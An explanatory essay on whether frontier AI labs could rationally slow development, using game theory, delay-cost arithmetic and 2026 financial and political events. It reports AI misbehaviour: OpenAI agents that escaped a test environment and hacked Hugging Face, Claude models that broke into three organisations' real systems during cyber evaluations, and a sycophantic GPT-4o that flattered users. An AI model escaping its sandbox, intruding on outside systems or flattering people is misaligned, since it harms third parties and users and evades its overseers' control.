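# Why frontier AI labs might rationally slow down, and why competition may stop them

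## What does it mean for an AI lab to slow down?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Meta runs another. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and people usually assume that each will race, meaning advance capabilities as fast as its resources allow. In September 2026, leading figures at four of these labs publicly backed pacing instead, their term for deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than a lab could, so that safety work can keep up. Whether pacing could be good business, and whether competitors would allow it, depends first on what the lab would slow.

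### Four things a lab can slow

An AI lab can slow down any of the following activities while the others continue. The lab trains a model by running a very large computation that adjusts the model until it performs well. Staff then use the model inside the company, often before anyone outside has seen it. Some of that use is for building the next model, such as writing code and running experiments. Finally, the lab releases the model to customers.

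OpenAI slowed down in several ways in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also cut internal use of the research prototype involved, deactivating and encrypting it and restricting researchers' access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers, though US officials forced it to do so.

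Slowing the use of AI to build its successor is the least familiar of these, and possibly the most important. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, so a strict limit on using AI to develop AI would affect most of the company's engineering work.

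Outsiders mostly see a lab's releases, which can be a misleading sign of how fast it is progressing. A lab that keeps a model off the market while its engineers make full use of it loses revenue but not much progress. Delaying a release also doesn't guard against accidents inside the lab. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Slowing down also differs from spending more on safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes "capability restraint" from safety progress and risk evaluation. A rich enough lab could hire more safety researchers and test its models more carefully without delaying the next one, but restraint can make it fall behind its competitors.

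### Alone, by agreement, or under a rule

A lab can slow down on its own, with no promise that its rivals will do the same (unilateral restraint). Several labs can also make a voluntary agreement to slow down, which each remains free to break. Or a law or enforceable agreement can require all competing labs to slow down.

The middle option may conflict with US antitrust law, which exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing among themselves to hold back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from cooperation that is demonstrably beneficial. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might also prevent such an agreement. This is one reason labs that say they want to slow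 down together keep turning to the government.

The self-interested case for slowing down is that a lab gives up some revenue now but makes fewer expensive mistakes and gains more influence over the rules it will have to follow. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a modest slowdown would benefit labs almost immediately. In his view, labs underinvest in safety so badly that moving resources into it would be "selfishly good" for each of them, and customers would buy more even if raw capabilities advanced a little more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) makes the political case in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggesting that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

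The argument against slowing down is that customers and investors go to whichever lab has the best model. If one lab slowed down, a less cautious rival would take its place and release the same technology at about the same time. The first lab would lose customers and investors without delaying the technology.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists usually model this kind of trap as a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that term for the labs' position in 2026. In the example below, two labs must each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is Lab A's.

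| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing too and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Lab A does better by racing in either case, and so does Lab B. Both therefore race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by pacing. Neither lab has to be foolish or malicious for this to happen, because racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does.

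People who argue that slowing down is in a lab's own interest are in effect disputing the payoffs in the table. If pacing gives a lab an extra 1.5 whatever its rival does, through avoided accidents and better relations with regulators, then pacing yields 4.5 against a pacing rival, where racing yields 4, and 2.5 against a racing rival, where racing yields 2. The dilemma disappears, and a selfish lab slows down. If the extra benefit is only 0.5, both labs still race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the private benefit of caution exceeds what a lab loses by letting a rival get ahead.

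A rule that binds both labs removes the two outcomes in which they act differently, without changing the payoffs. That leaves a choice between 3 each and 2 each, so there is no dilemma.

The table leaves out many things, including other labs, repeated decisions, and people who own no shares in either company but would suffer from a disaster. It may also be the wrong model of the situation. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) objects that people imagine coordination as a heroic refusal to defect when every incentive favors defecting, while most coordination is more ordinary. For example, people all over the world avoid eating sand because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Similarly, if some AI systems would be ruinous to their own makers, a lab that understood this would gain nothing by building them first. But labs would have to recognize the danger before they built the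 systems, which is far from certain.

### Moral reasons and selfish ones

A lab's leaders may also slow down because they think it is wrong to endanger other people. Unlike self-interest, this reason should still hold, at least up to a point, when slowing down loses the lab money. Outsiders have trouble telling the two motives apart because lab leaders usually give both at once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called building AI too fast "reckless" and said Anthropic aims to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Altman has said that pacing is "in everyone's interest", which includes both the public and OpenAI's shareholders.

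The critic Dave Karpf does not think the two motives are compatible. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Altman, by contrast, announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei later answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepted about half of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

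### How the idea reached the chief executives

In December 2022, Grace argued that the first-pass answer to whether anyone should try to slow some AI research ought to be "probably", and that people should think hard before dismissing the idea. Slowing, as she defined it, could mean less progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, or a halt to particular kinds of work until researchers were confident of their safety. At the time, even people who feared that AI might kill everyone tended to dismiss a slowdown. They said that careful labs would fall behind reckless ones, that nobody could coordinate the whole world, and that a few years' delay would be futile anyway.

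The best part of her argument was a list of valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, among them nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that economic forces don't always win. They are less informative about a technology that several well-funded companies are building at once, each able to see what the others are doing.

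A few months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it, but the labs did not stop. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Amodei wrote that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

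The speed of AI progress in 2026 changed minds inside the labs. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly call for a means of pausing AI development worldwide, Axios reported. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, saying that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help but was accelerating AI development at an alarming rate.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs (Willison later gave the number as 1,324) published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development,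 but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Who signed the statement mattered more than how many did. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. According to an early count that Mowshowitz reproduced, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. The signers did not all agree on slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one would stop unilaterally and that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained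 that the wording was still too soft.

By early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was going further than the statement. No lab, Pachocki wrote in a post that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.)

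Amodei's essay, published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents fanatically pursued a goal and attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that the old objection that a slowdown would waste time no longer applied, because current models had become "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research. He thought even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

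The plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each lab, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders check what a lab does but does not by itself slow AI development.

Berkowitz records that the endorsements came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. At 12:30, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. In the same post, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through. Such agreement is rare among these people, but it committed them to little on pace, since none of the three replies named a speed, a date or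 a model that a lab would hold back.

In the November follow-up, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### The case against slowing

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. A day later, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson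 was milder, supporting some safety measures without panic or the loss of the American advantage.

Without the invective, Trump's argument is the prisoner's dilemma with countries in place of companies. If China will race regardless, slowing down only leaves the United States with the worst outcome. Amodei conceded part of this, writing that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows. The disagreement is over how large that lead is and whether China might agree to slow as well.

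David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, argued that the labs set the pace and so can change it. If their leaders did not want superintelligence, Sacks wrote in a post quoted by Superville and Tang, the simplest course was for them "to agree not to build it". If Anthropic and OpenAI waited for the government instead, that would prove that they wanted regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI developers, with no system of official approval. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political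 ploy for major players*, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose public warnings helped cause the alarm.

Sacks's dare is a fair test of the labs' sincerity, and it directly challenges their claim that none of them can slow down alone. But it is hard to reconcile with the other argument Sacks promoted the same day, that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. If that is true, a lab that took the dare would be doing what Trump most wants to avoid.

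## What does a delay cost a lab, and when is it worth paying?

A lab tempted to take up Sacks's dare would first want to know the price. Suppose that it cares only about its own value and leaves the safety of everyone else to other people. It should then delay a model when

(fall in the chance of a company-ending disaster × the company's value) + (fall in expected ordinary losses) + (value of better rules)

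is greater than

(profit forgone) + (value lost to rivals).

Profit forgone and value lost to rivals together make up the cost of delay.

A company-ending disaster is any event that leaves shareholders with nothing, such as a catastrophe that kills everyone, a damages award larger than the company's value, or an accident that leads the government to shut the lab down. A delay's benefit to the lab depends on how many percentage points it takes off the chance of such a disaster, so a delay that cuts the chance from 4% to 3% removes one point. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so if an accident would do ten times that much harm to the rest of the world, a purely selfish lab ignores the excess. Insurance won't help much. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic's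 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Ordinary losses are losses a company survives, such as lawsuits, repairs, and customers who leave after a security breach. "Expected" means the lab multiplies each loss by its probability.

Behaving cautiously can earn a lab better rules, meaning laws that suit it more. It can also have the opposite effect, because governments sometimes punish restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was limiting how its models were used, not how fast it developed them, but Nolan notes that it warned investors it could lose customers over the dispute.

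Profit forgone is what the lab would have earned from the new model during the delay, minus what it saves by waiting. Value lost to rivals covers the lasting damage from customers who sign with a competitor and stay there, researchers who leave, and investors who come to expect the lab to have a smaller share of the market. A finance department can estimate the profit forgone reasonably well, but it can only guess at the value lost to rivals, because that depends on what other companies do.

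### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company worth $1,000 billion is considering a six-week delay. Waiting would forgo $15 billion in profit, avoid $2 billion in ordinary losses, and bring rules worth $4 billion more to the company. The delay would therefore cost a net $9 billion, or 0.9% of the company's value. If rivals gain nothing, the delay breaks even when it cuts the chance of ruin by 0.9 percentage points.

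Suppose rivals also take 5% of the company's value, or $50 billion. The delay then costs the lab $59 billion, so it must cut the chance of ruin by 5.9 percentage points to be worth it.

| Share of company value lost to rivals | Cost of delay | Fall in chance of ruin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15 billion | 0.9 points |
| 1% | $25 billion | 1.9 points |
| 2% | $35 billion | 2.9 points |
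| 5% | $65 billion | 5.9 points |
| 10% | $115 billion | 10.9 points |

Each 1% of value that goes to rivals raises the bar for delaying by exactly one percentage point. This holds for a company of any size, because losses from ruin and losses to rivals are both shares of the same total. The other entries matter much less. Doubling the avoided losses lowers the bar by 0.2 points, and doubling the value of better rules lowers it by 0.4.

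A delay also can't remove more risk than the lab faced to begin with. If the model had a 3% chance of ruining the company, a delay that shifted 5% of the company's value to rivals would not be worthwhile, however well the lab used the time.

The decision depends on how much a six-week delay by Anthropic alone would lower the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei has put that chance at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but his estimate covers every lab and has no six-week limit. If a rival would build much the same system anyway, Anthropic's delay could lower the chance by almost nothing.

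### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November.

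Six weeks of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate come to about $8 billion. A six-week delay would cost less than that at first, because customers would keep paying for the models they already use and the lab would lose only the extra sales from the new model. The invented $15 billion therefore looks high for a company of Anthropic's size.

The lost sales grow over time, though. If all of Anthropic's growth depended on the delayed model and continued at 47% a quarter, a six-week delay would leave sales about 16% lower at every later date. Assuming that all growth depends on one model is pessimistic, since a company can also grow by selling existing models to new customers, but the possible loss explains why fast-growing labs are so reluctant to wait.

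A lab can also earn money from a model while holding it back from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to selected organizations in a program called Glasswing. Nolan (2026) cited early estimates that Anthropic could charge them roughly five times as much as for Opus, the model's predecessor. Anthropic had promised to cover the first $100 million of the participants' costs, so the estimate is better evidence of future prices than of immediate income. Still, a lab gives up less revenue by delaying general release if customers will pay extra for early, restricted access.

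### Bills that come due anyway

By early November, Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes reported another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

These bills should not affect the decision to delay unless waiting would leave the lab unable to pay them. The lab owes the money whether or not it ships a model, so waiting doesn't add to the debt.

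Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that some of its agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and put the company's access to computing at risk. A long enough delay could therefore ruin the company financially.

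A six-week delay would come nowhere near exhausting Anthropic's cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue. It also had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A lab with less cash and similar commitments would have much less freedom to wait.

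A lab can keep using its computers during a slowdown. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs slow down by moving computing power from capabilities research to serving customers. In their illustration, slowing down cuts the research share of a lab's computing from 66% to 20% and raises the customer share from about a fifth to 51%.

This would recover some of the forgone profit, as long as customers wanted more of the existing models. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing it needed, which suggests that they would. But demand for an old model could disappear quickly if a competitor released a clearly better one.

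### How quickly a lead disappears

In early June 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's lab, largely because it had focused early on business customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cautioned that the lead could be "fleeting", particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. On June 2 Anthropic said that many other developers might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). If a lead lasts that long, a six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of it.

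Anthropic's commercial momentum faded sooner. Mowshowitz writes that the company struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and connects this to a period when its models worked less well in practice. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, Anthropic's data retention policy put some of them off a newer model called Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A seasonal dip in usage and the difficulty of sustaining 144% quarterly growth may also have contributed. When the revenue figure came out, Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, which would be $40 billion for a company worth $1,000 billion. That is close to the 5% that made the invented delay so hard to justify. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was this small only because traders already knew about the problems with the models.

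Judging by these figures, falling behind seems expensive, but the damage may not last. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and customers who leave quickly for a better model can come back just as quickly. If they do, a short delay costs a lab little more than some weeks of profit.

A delay can destroy 5% of a lab's value only if something stops the lab from catching up afterwards. Long contracts could do this, and so could recursive self-improvement, because a rival that gets a better model first can use it to build the next one.

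### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus (an S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public) came out on October 26, 2026, and devotes about 90 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. The company added that capabilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

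Anthropic said that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). For example, it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic also warned that its directors must consider its public-benefit purpose and the other people it affects, which might conflict with shareholders' interests.

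Anthropic promised investors no more on pacing than Amodei had in September. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, any measure beyond the embedded evaluators has to apply across the industry. He also identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a risk out of its prospectus if that risk later comes true. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to include everything, and a warning there is not necessarily a forecast. The statement about recursive self-improvement is more informative, because it is part of Anthropic's explanation of how it will make money. Mowshowitz suspects the opposite bias on safety, with Anthropic playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices so that it would sound like a normal company.

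If Anthropic is right about recursive self-improvement, giving it up alone would cost the company most of its value, and no plausible fall in the chance of ruin could make up for that. A rule for all labs would prevent most of this loss by slowing rivals too, so Amodei can promote recursive self-improvement to investors and ask Congress for a speed limit on it without contradicting himself. Anthropic will do much less on its own. In November it adopted a 14-day wait before new models help build their successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep up.

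Investors who dislike a delay can put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and makes the stock less attractive to employees, and Anthropic has reason to care about both because it has commitments of $895 billion. The pressure doesn't come through shareholder votes because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

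### How investors have reacted so far

OpenAI has avoided this kind of pressure for now by postponing its listing on safety grounds. Altman made the decision public on September 12, according to Berkowitz and Phifer's *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI shelves public listing amid increasing warnings* (2026) reports that the company might be close to a safety pact with other labs and that Altman said it felt no pressure to go public.

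Staying private makes a future slowdown easier because the company has no public share price to fall when it announces one. But postponing a listing doesn't itself slow a model's development, and it gives up a chance to raise money from the public, which matters for a company that spends so much on computing. OpenAI may have had other motives. A company heading for an adjusted operating loss of more than $10 billion in the quarter might not want to disclose its finances.

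Anthropic went ahead with its listing and priced its shares at $83. They opened 34% higher when trading began on November 19, EconoTimes reported. The next week they dipped below $83. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, according to The Straits Times.

One morning's trading shows at most that investors didn't panic, which isn't enough to conclude that they reward caution. The stock was eleven days old and had already fallen from a third above its issue price to below it. Amodei's essay contained other news, including a proposal for federal legislation. The delay also wasn't a complete surprise, since Anthropic had already told investors about a postponement of more than a month. An 8% rise could therefore hide even a 5% loss caused by the delay. To isolate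 the delay's effect, an analyst would at least have to subtract that day's movement in similar AI stocks and compare the remainder with the stock's usual daily swings.

### Why waiting can be valuable

A lab that waits can change its plans as it learns more. Economists call this chance to act later with better information a real option. It is worth most when a step is hard to reverse and useful information is coming. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) traces the standard result to a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who showed that a firm facing enough uncertainty does better to postpone an irreversible investment until it knows more.

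In another invented example, a new model has a 30% chance of a hidden flaw. It will earn the lab $40 billion if it is sound and cost it $60 billion if it is flawed. Releasing it now is worth 0.7 × $40 billion minus 0.3 × $60 billion, or $10 billion on average. The lab could instead spend six weeks on tests that would reveal any flaw. The delay would reduce the earnings from a sound model to $36 billion, but the lab could cancel a flawed one and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × $36 billion, or $25.2 billion on average.

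Now add a rival that might release first and take the whole market, leaving the lab with nothing.

| | 30% chance of a flaw | 10% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Test first, no rival | $25.2 billion | $32.4 billion |
| Test first, 50% chance that a rival takes the market | $12.6 billion | $16.2 billion |

With a 30% chance of a flaw, the lab should test first unless its rival has more than about a 60% chance of beating it to market. With a 10% chance of a flaw, testing is barely worthwhile even without a rival, and a 7% or 8% chance of losing the market is enough to make the lab release at once. Fear of a rival is therefore most likely to change a lab's decision when the lab thinks its model is probably fine.

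The benefit of a delay comes entirely from the tests. A lab that learned nothing from them would release the same flawed model six weeks later. So Amodei's claim that safety researchers can learn a great deal from current models matters commercially as well as morally. If he is wrong, a delay helps the lab much less.

The value of waiting also depends on whether a lab can undo the step it is delaying. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so an ordinary release is partly reversible, although any damage already done is not. It can't get back weights that thieves have copied. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay training a model until security improves than to delay releasing a chatbot in order to polish it.

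Waiting can still have value when firms compete. Tan describes a 2002 model by the economist Helen Weeds in which rival firms all hold back when the technology is uncertain enough. Tan reaches a bleaker result for a disaster that would ruin every competitor, whoever caused it. Because waiting doesn't protect a lab from its rival's mistakes, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the lab's decision about when to move. A selfish lab therefore has more reason to wait when its own mistake would mainly hurt itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or stolen models, than when the mistake would ruin everyone.

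## Which costly mistakes can slower releases prevent?

A selfish lab has the most reason to delay a release when it would bear the harm from its own mistake, but labs bear only part of that harm. The lab pays for repairs and lawsuits, and it loses customers. If the mistake turns voters or legislators against AI companies in general, every lab bears some of the harm. The public bears the rest, such as stolen data, damaged systems and injuries.

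A lab deciding how long to delay a release counts all of its own losses but only its share of the industry's. It might even gain from a harsh new law that hurt its rivals more. It considers the public's losses only if they could lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation.

Suppose that an accident would cost a lab $1 billion directly. A backlash would cost the industry another $4 billion, of which this lab would bear a quarter. The public would lose $20 billion, and courts would make the lab repay a tenth of that. The lab would then pay $4 billion ($1 billion + $1 billion + $2 billion) for an accident that cost everyone, including the lab, $25 billion. A delay that made the accident 10 percentage points less likely would be worth $2.5 billion to everyone but only $400 million to the lab. If the delay cost the lab $1 billion, the lab would not wait. The $21 billion that the lab would not bear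 is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. The main part of the attack began on July 8, 2026, and peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19. The company found evidence on July 20 that the agents were its own and said so publicly on July 21.

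OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents also entered four accounts on four other online services, but it saw no sign of wider harm to those services. Amodei called the economic damage minimal. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

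OpenAI mostly lost time. It imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", cut back some training, and spent five weeks on an investigation before publishing its findings. The attack also harmed competitors. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, puts it first among three causes of a shift in public opinion about AI, followed by misuse by people and scientists' accumulating warnings. By the November midterm elections there was a broad voter backlash, though CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also connects it to data centers and Silicon Valley's political influence.

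A later release date would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were taking an internal test. OpenAI needed to delay the test until it could see what they were doing. The activity that led to the breach had begun in May, and OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. By late August, five weeks after the attack, it was monitoring the agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely. It could probably have made many of these improvements with five weeks of work beforehand, although it learned where to look from the attack.

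### Anthropic's milder incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents happened in April. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

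Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic said that checking the connection more carefully before each test and monitoring the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner. It began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, so a very short delay in April might have been enough to catch the problem.

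Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about, so Anthropic would have had little reason to look if it had cared only about money.

### The flattering chatbot

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

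According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

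More time would have helped only if OpenAI had spent it on the testers' complaint. Another month of the same tests would have produced the same good scores. A few days of work on a test for flattery might have confirmed the testers' warning. OpenAI later promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the other numbers look good.

The withdrawal caused OpenAI some embarrassment and took a few days of work. A lab has little commercial incentive to find this sort of fault, because many customers enjoy it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company soon restored it for paying customers.

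### What lawsuits add

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says its protections for young users lead the industry.

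There is some evidence that OpenAI hurried. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had cut no corners. But that testing was meant to catch catastrophic dangers, and more of it would not have shown how the model treats an unhappy teenager over several months. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testers can simulate long conversations before a release, so extra time could have exposed this weakness if they had thought to look for it. Delay is less relevant to the complaint that OpenAI misdescribed its product, because an honest description takes no extra time.

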